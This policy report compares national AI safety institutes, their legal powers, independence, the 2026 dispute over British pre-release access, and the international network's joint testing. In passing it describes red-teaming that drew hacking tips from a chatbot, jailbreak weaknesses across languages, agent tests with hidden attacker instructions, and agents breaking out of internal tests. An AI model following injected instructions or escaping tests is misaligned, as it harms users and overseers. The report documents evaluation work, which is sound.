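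None of the institutes' own accounts of this work shows that it led organisations to use more AI, or to use it better, than they would have otherwise. J-AISI reports how many guides it published and how many organisations joined its groups. The Singaporean organisers counted companies and industries, and the British roadmap estimated the size of the market.

The GSA is well placed to test whether its new checklists help agencies deploy AI. It could give them to some agencies six months before others, then compare how many trials become regular services and how many of those services are later withdrawn. It would need both numbers because a good checklist should also stop some projects. If an agency tests a benefits assistant and cancels it because it gives one claimant in twenty the wrong advice, adoption is lower even though the checklist worked.

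## Do safety institutes need legal powers?

A legal right to access models would help most against a company that refuses access for its own reasons. It would have helped Britain less in September 2026, when the obstacle was the American government. Of the four institutes compared, only the EU AI Office can demand access to a model or have a developer fined. British MPs want a new regulator with such powers, and members of Congress have tried to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, but both are still proposals.

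### What each institute can do

| | UK AISI | CAISI | J-AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a model? | No | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Publish results? | Yes, without the most dangerous details | Yes, but reportedly under White House limits since June 2026 | Yes, though mostly guides so far | Yes, but must protect trade secrets |
| Delay a release? | No | No | No | Not by withholding approval, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
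| Impose a fine? | No | No | No | Through the Commission, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Resources | About $80 million a year; 100 to 200 staff | About $10 million a year | About 30 staff | About 140 staff, 40 of them on AI safety |

The British budget figure is inferred from Associated Press (2026), which put CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of it. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article carried by the Indian Express in May, gives total government backing of £360 million, which would last about six years at that rate. It also puts the staff at roughly 100, half the number Japan's cabinet used as its benchmark. One of the two staff figures may include only technical staff.

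CAISI is stronger than this table suggests, because it belongs to the department that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June. No one in the UK government has comparable leverage. After the withdrawal, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* predicted that government involvement would become normal for frontier releases.

"Legal powers" can mean several things. A law might only guarantee that an institute exists and has a budget, as South Korea's does. An institute with only those guarantees could still need developers' permission to see their models. A law might also give the institute a right to see models, or go further and let officials stop a release.

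### The case for voluntary access

A company with a legal duty to provide access may provide only what its lawyers say the duty requires, while one that wants the institute's help may offer much more, such as a version of its model without safeguards or an afternoon with the engineers who built those safeguards. UK AISI's red team recently got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said the companies try to fix the problems the team finds and report back.

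Voluntary access has also been fast. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test it, and it published findings six days later. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited five months for the same model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA is not the AI Office, whose enforcement powers began only in August, so this is no test of the AI Act. But Britain got there first by having testers the company wanted to work with. (OpenAI gave ENISA its GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, so the developer's attitude seems to matter a great deal.)

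Agreements are also easier to change than laws. CAISI renegotiated its deals with OpenAI and Anthropic and signed three more without going to Congress. If Parliament had written a testing law in 2023, it would probably have focused on what a chatbot might tell a terrorist, and might well have missed agents that break out of a company's internal tests.

Legal powers could also make it harder for UK AISI to recruit scientists. It pays less than AI companies do, and people like Davies join it to break models rather than draft penalty notices. Engineers at a company may talk less freely to a tester whose notes could end up in an enforcement file. This is plausible, though hard to measure.

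Voluntary testing can put pressure on companies that don't take part. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) gives the example of facial recognition. Since 2017, NIST has tested software that developers choose to submit and ranked it by how accurately it identifies people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers can compare products, so developers have a commercial reason to take part. This incentive is weaker for frontier models, because few buyers choose an office assistant based on how little it would help someone produce anthrax.

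### The case for a legal duty

Companies have the most reason to refuse access when a model is alarming, when a rival is about to launch or when they expect a bad result. An institute without legal powers could therefore build an excellent record of cooperation by testing thirty manageable models, yet never see the one that is unmanageable.

Access also does not let UK AISI overrule a company that disagrees with it about whether a model's safeguards are strong enough. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees described commercial pressures and contract terms that discourage staff from raising concerns.

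In 2024, when the UK's AI Safety Institute was still new, MPs were already concerned about reports that developers weren't giving it the early access they had promised at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* accompanied a report in which the committee wanted the government to name any developer that refused access. Naming companies requires no new law and is easy to try first, but it would annoy the companies whose goodwill the institute needs.

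A duty would still achieve little without money and secure computers. British regulators told MPs in February 2026 that statutory powers alone would not be enough, as Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports. Some evaluations also require a full copy of the model, which foreign spies would want to steal. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a facility for CAISI that could withstand attacks by hostile states. It estimates that the enlarged center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. With its present funding of $10 million, CAISI would take a serious risk by demanding copies of the most dangerous models. UK AISI mostly tests through developers' online interfaces, so a British duty could start with those.

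### The access dispute of September and October 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after UK AISI had tested it. Anthropic did not share its new Mythos 5.1 with the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had the model. ENISA didn't have it either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

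Henry de Zoete, one of UK AISI's directors, acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He added that the institute could still test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps".

Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint attributes the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request in a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who was in New York that week proposing a leading international role for the institute.

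The official's reasoning has some merit. If a model can find serious flaws in American power stations, Washington will want to start fixing them before anyone else has the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the June executive order already offered the US government a look at covered models before any "trusted partner". Nobody has established whether the request was also the reason for Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, which came weeks before Politico's story.

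The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That example doesn't clearly confirm a reversal, because the reported request named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Narayan didn't list the other models, so his statement doesn't show whether the institute ever got Mythos 5.1.

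Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper stories. The actual interruption may have been longer or shorter, and for Mythos 5.1 it was certainly longer. Narayan didn't promise that the access would last. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country that depends on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

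### Would a British law have made a difference?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament can still regulate what foreign companies sell in Britain, as the EU does in its own market. Suppose a law barred anyone from offering a frontier model to British customers until UK AISI had had it for two weeks. OpenAI would have to share each new model or give up British sales for a while, and it would probably share.

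That law would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering the model in Britain and there was no sale to block. Parliament could try to tie the duty to something else, such as a developer's London office, but the company could move the office. Developers increasingly give the models that matter most for security only to a small group of approved organisations, so any rule based on sales would miss many of them.

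Much would also depend on how firmly Washington objected. In September it made a request, and a legal duty to Britain would have given a company a respectable reason to decline. But the White House could have turned that request into an order in an afternoon. In June the Commerce Department did use a binding order, and a company that can't obey both governments will most likely obey the one that can shut down its main business.

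So a British law might have got OpenAI's next model to the institute on time, but it probably would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1. It would be useful mainly in more ordinary cases that involve no American official, such as when a developer that is behind schedule skips the British tests or sells hospitals a model that no outsider has examined.

### How independent are the institutes?

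UK AISI has a reason to keep developers happy as long as they can refuse it access to their next model. Its published findings are unflattering to them, but this pressure could affect smaller decisions, such as whether to name a model or how long to wait before publishing.

Other evaluators have a similar problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript on Byrne's website. Some of those redactions may protect genuine secrets, but readers can't tell which. A right of access and a right to publish would let an institute release findings that embarrass a company without risking its access for the next evaluation.

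The institutes also hire from the companies they test, because few other people know how to do the work. UK AISI's staff include intelligence officers, academics and former employees of technology companies, who have a reason to go back because industry pays better. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic in a year might hesitate to write a harsh report on Claude, perhaps without noticing.

The usual remedies for conflicts of interest are to sell shares, stay out of decisions about a former employer and wait before joining a company one has tested. The September letter about Matt Clifford, published by UK Parliament, concerned a harder case because he was to stay on as chair of ARIA, a government research agency, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. The science committee's chair asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him step out of the room. Cavanaugh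 and Camilleri want UK AISI to plan research with ARIA, so the answer could affect the institute too.

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to run the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but was out of the job after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him.

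Burns had a conflict of interest because he had recently worked for a developer, and the White House was entitled to care about that. But it could have kept him as director and excluded him from Anthropic's evaluations. Removing him so quickly made the center's leadership seem to depend on which company the president was quarrelling with. Any successor now knows that a director can be removed quickly, which is a poor start for someone who may have to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous.

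A law could give the director a fixed term and require written reasons for a dismissal. UK AISI's directors also lack this statutory protection, but they still sent Burnham their November warning. Legal powers alone wouldn't make an institute independent. The EU AI Office has more of them than any other institute covered here, but it is still part of the Commission, whose political leaders also want Europe to adopt AI quickly.

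### What British MPs have proposed

The British government once promised much of what its critics now want. In January 2025 it agreed that AI needed its own law and planned to give the institute a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the bill would make developers' voluntary promises binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. The bill never appeared, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under Burnham by September 2026.

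Two parliamentary committees took the idea up again that autumn. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The regulator would be able to test systems before release and withdraw risky ones, according to the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor in *AI & Human Rights* (2026), who doubt that one body could know enough about every industry. The government had two months to reply and missed the deadline.

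The business committee's proposal of 18 November targets frontier developers more directly. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use. A big change to a model or its safeguards would trigger a new assessment. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

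ControlAI would instead turn UK AISI into the regulator and have it license developers. That would be simpler, and the people making decisions would understand the tests. But the committee's division seems better, because the institute's scientists could keep working with developers without having to punish them. Developers will still know that whatever they tell the institute may reach the regulator, and they could protect themselves by telling the institute less, so the regulator needs its own right to demand evidence.

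Ministers haven't committed to a bill. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he announced that ministers would look at amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the plan created no new regulatory power and had no timetable. She also noted, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, that any duty to report might fall on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident, rather than on the AI companies.

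Burnham moved closer to the committee's position when Byrne questioned him. One of his four principles for AI was independent verification, possibly by experts based inside the companies. But the testing that 10 Downing Street offered developers is voluntary. Commons committees normally give ministers two months to reply, so a formal answer isn't due until January 2027.

### The American bills

Most American proposals would make CAISI permanent without giving it any power over developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, tried to establish it in law through a spending bill in 2024, and in February 2025 he promised to try again. By the middle of that year, members of both parties had introduced bills in both chambers. Tom's Hardware reported that none had passed by 5 May 2026.

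Brookings, too, recommends a permanent center, with testing still voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists memo goes a little further. It asks the White House to study whether the center needs a right to see models, or the power to demand evidence after an accident, as American air crash investigators have, but it doesn't recommend granting either power straight away.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. What they will do about AI is still unclear, and some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special AI panel because it would take work away from them. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hold the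 industry back. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

A bill that only made CAISI permanent would have a better chance than one that put new duties on developers. Republicans have sponsored such bills before, and Trump's AI Action Plan gives the center a leading role in national security testing. But unpassed bills lapse when the Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to start again.

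## How do safety institutes work together across borders?

Institutes from nine countries and the EU belong to an international network, where they compare testing methods and sometimes test a model together. Even members without a frontier AI developer can use what the others learn, but membership doesn't give them access to unreleased models. China and India aren't members. Britain coordinates the network and also wants the G20 to agree on AI safety principles in 2027. The United States opposes international regulation, so any agreement will probably be voluntary.

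### From Seoul to San Diego

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later their institutes met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the network's *Mission statement* (2024). Its membership has not changed since the launch and consists of Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

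The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Members confirmed the name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, when Britain also became coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is dated 9 December 2025, though MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) puts it a day earlier. Some pages about tests from early 2025 also use the new name because governments updated them later.

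The network has dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes did. Its members still want different things from it. British ministers talk about trust and adoption, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists CAISI's aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". How to measure models is probably one of the few AI topics on which all ten members can still cooperate.

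### Why the same test gives different results

Members have published three joint exercises, all meant to improve testing methods more than to judge particular models:

| Exercise | Members that took part | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| Early 2025 | All except the United States | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
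| Mid-2025 | All except the United States | Several, unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking puzzles |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, the same school maths problems. The model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The institutes compared code and records and found two causes, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Their software used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text and set different limits on how much the model could write. When they aligned those settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

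The gap was bigger on the reading test, where the American team measured a score of 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. No team had made a mistake this time, but the Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. That extra effort makes sense for an institute that wants to know the most a model can do, but not for a council that wants to know what its staff will get from a chatbot in everyday use.

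### Ten languages

Singapore's institute led the second exercise, for which members translated over 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against requests to violate intellectual property.

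Testing models in different languages raises practical problems. A literal translation often makes a poor test, because an English name in the middle of a Telugu sentence is unusual input for the model. Refusals also vary by culture. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, the models avoided a blunt no, which would seem rude, so a marker looking for a blunt no could miss a refusal. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions.

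### Agents

The network's third exercise was its largest, and members published the results when they met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). In the part on fraud and data leaks, agents had to refuse harmful tasks, ignore an attacker's hidden instructions and handle harmless but risky tasks with care. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in 23%. The best results in the earlier chatbot exercise were close to 99%.

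Those rates somewhat overstate the danger, because in some of the harmless tasks an agent failed if it couldn't use the tools. The testers ran only 156 tasks in each language, once each.

The Canadian team found an example of how a safety score can mislead. The smaller model leaked less information in Farsi than in English, by eight percentage points. The team thought this was because the model was worse at following Farsi instructions, including the attacker's. If that's right, the model will become less safe in Farsi as it gets better at the language.

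Testers also tried using two AI models to mark the results, which is much cheaper than using people. The better of the two disagreed with human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and both were usually too lenient. In one case, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI markers classed the task as harmless.

For the hacking puzzles, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office changed one setting at a time on two open-weight models. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. Doubling the token budget to 5 million barely helped, though more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a larger effect. On one set of puzzles, one model's average score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

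Broken tests were a bigger worry. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. The records showed possible faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, but an institute that didn't read the records would have blamed the model for all of them.

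### What the members have agreed

In February 2026 the network published a list of points its members agreed on, set out in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain the main findings so non-specialists can follow them. Members hadn't settled how to test a whole AI system as opposed to a model, or how much to publish about dangerous abilities.

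The first full guide followed in July, when members met in Seoul. It advises testers comparing models to always mark answers in the same way, but allows them to adapt the instructions to each model when measuring its best performance. This advice fits the lesson of the 2024 maths and reading tests.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers who run tests that others have written and that software can score. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, experiments with human users, the interpretation of results, or most of the problems specific to testing agents. The guide is a reasonable starting point for a new testing firm, but UK AISI's most important findings came from the kinds of test it omits.

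Three members have published papers on the open questions, which the AI Security Institute summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's paper covers testing whole systems, which is the problem a hospital has with its discharge assistant. Canada argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding details such as test questions on biological weapons. France advises testers with little money to ask first what result would change somebody's decision, and to start with quick tests. The members plan to work on agents next.

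### What a country without frontier developers gains

Kenya shows what a smaller member can do. Its team wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise and helped analyse the hacking results. It didn't have to build testing software, because Britain's Inspect and Singapore's equivalent, Moonshot, are free. If a Kenyan bank wants to put an open-weight model on its helpline, people in Nairobi can now test it in Kiswahili, which an American developer may never do, using methods that nine other members helped to develop.

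The network can't give Kenya access to unreleased models. All the models named in its joint exercises were open-weight, so anyone could download them. Even Britain, which coordinates the network, lost early access in September 2026 when another member's government intervened. Kenya would learn about a dangerous new ability only if the developer, or a government with early access, chose to tell it.

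Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help them with testing. But close allies will probably keep the most sensitive findings among themselves. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which they will share such findings through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Only four of the network's ten members belong to that alliance. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* adds that Britain and Canada will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

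### China, India and the summits

India and China are not in the network, which started before India announced its safety institute and before China presented its association abroad. India's absence looks like a missed opportunity, since the members tested models in Hindi and Telugu without its institute. China's absence is easier to explain, given what CAISI wants from the network.

Both countries do take part in the summits. In Paris in February 2025, they were among the dozens of countries, including China, that signed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain had launched the first safety institutes, but neither signed, as The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports. US Vice President J. D. Vance warned the meeting that regulation could hold AI back.

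Network members planned to use India's February 2026 summit to compare what they had learned. Governments also used the event to announce their own projects. Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Tokyo would host ministers in March from countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 framework for discussing AI rules (Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*).

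UK AISI started the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend. When Britain announced the first grants, the fund had over £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic, Australia's safety institute and a Canadian research body among the other backers. The fund supports useful work that might otherwise lack funding, but some of its money comes from companies whose models UK AISI tests.

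### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought governments and AI companies together again, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to have ways of shutting systems down. The signatories also want a public collection of test results in standard formats, and plan to build on the network's methods, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). This would help countries like Kenya, which could look up results they could not produce themselves.

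Only six governments signed the international declaration on AI safety and security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google and Meta did not. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States and China did not sign either, and that nobody has explained how to enforce the promises. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that Japan took part in the meeting but declined to sign because it didn't want to commit to a particular approach yet.

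### The Manchester Compact

Burnham told the UN in September 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). After UK AISI's warning letter in November, he gave the plan a name and four principles, which 10 Downing Street calls guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
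- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI works for the public good, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

UK AISI is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Leaders would then have until their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 to agree on them, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

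The G20 has a big advantage over the network because China and India belong to it. It also has a record of agreeing on AI. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race or a rivalry. But it is easy to talk of cooperation when nothing is binding, and the G20's 2019 AI principles were explicitly non-binding. Burnham's second and third principles would place greater demands on particular companies, most of them American.

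Washington is the main obstacle to international cooperation. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that the American administration resists international regulation and that few people know what final form Britain's plan will take. Burnham needs both American and Chinese approval, and will probably start private talks rather than make a big move in Miami. One insider compared the approach to a "coalition of the willing", in which the countries that agree go ahead first.

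OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call although the US government didn't, which suggests that a compact without the United States could still include some of the leading developers. Those companies would remain subject to US government orders, though.

Agreement on voluntary standards looks more realistic. In September the White House accepted a role for independent auditors in its accord with AI companies, so outside checks needn't divide the two governments. The industry is also willing to sign up to general principles. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies joined King Charles to launch the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*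 (2026).

Japan hopes to host an AI summit. In December 2025 the government was aiming for 2028, according to The Japan News' *Japan Aims to Host AI Summit in 2028 to Ensure Safety* (2025), but by November 2026 Takaichi spoke only of "an early date" (Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*). If the summit takes place in 2028, governments could use it to check whether companies have reported incidents and opened their models to outside experts, as they would be asked to do under the Manchester Compact.
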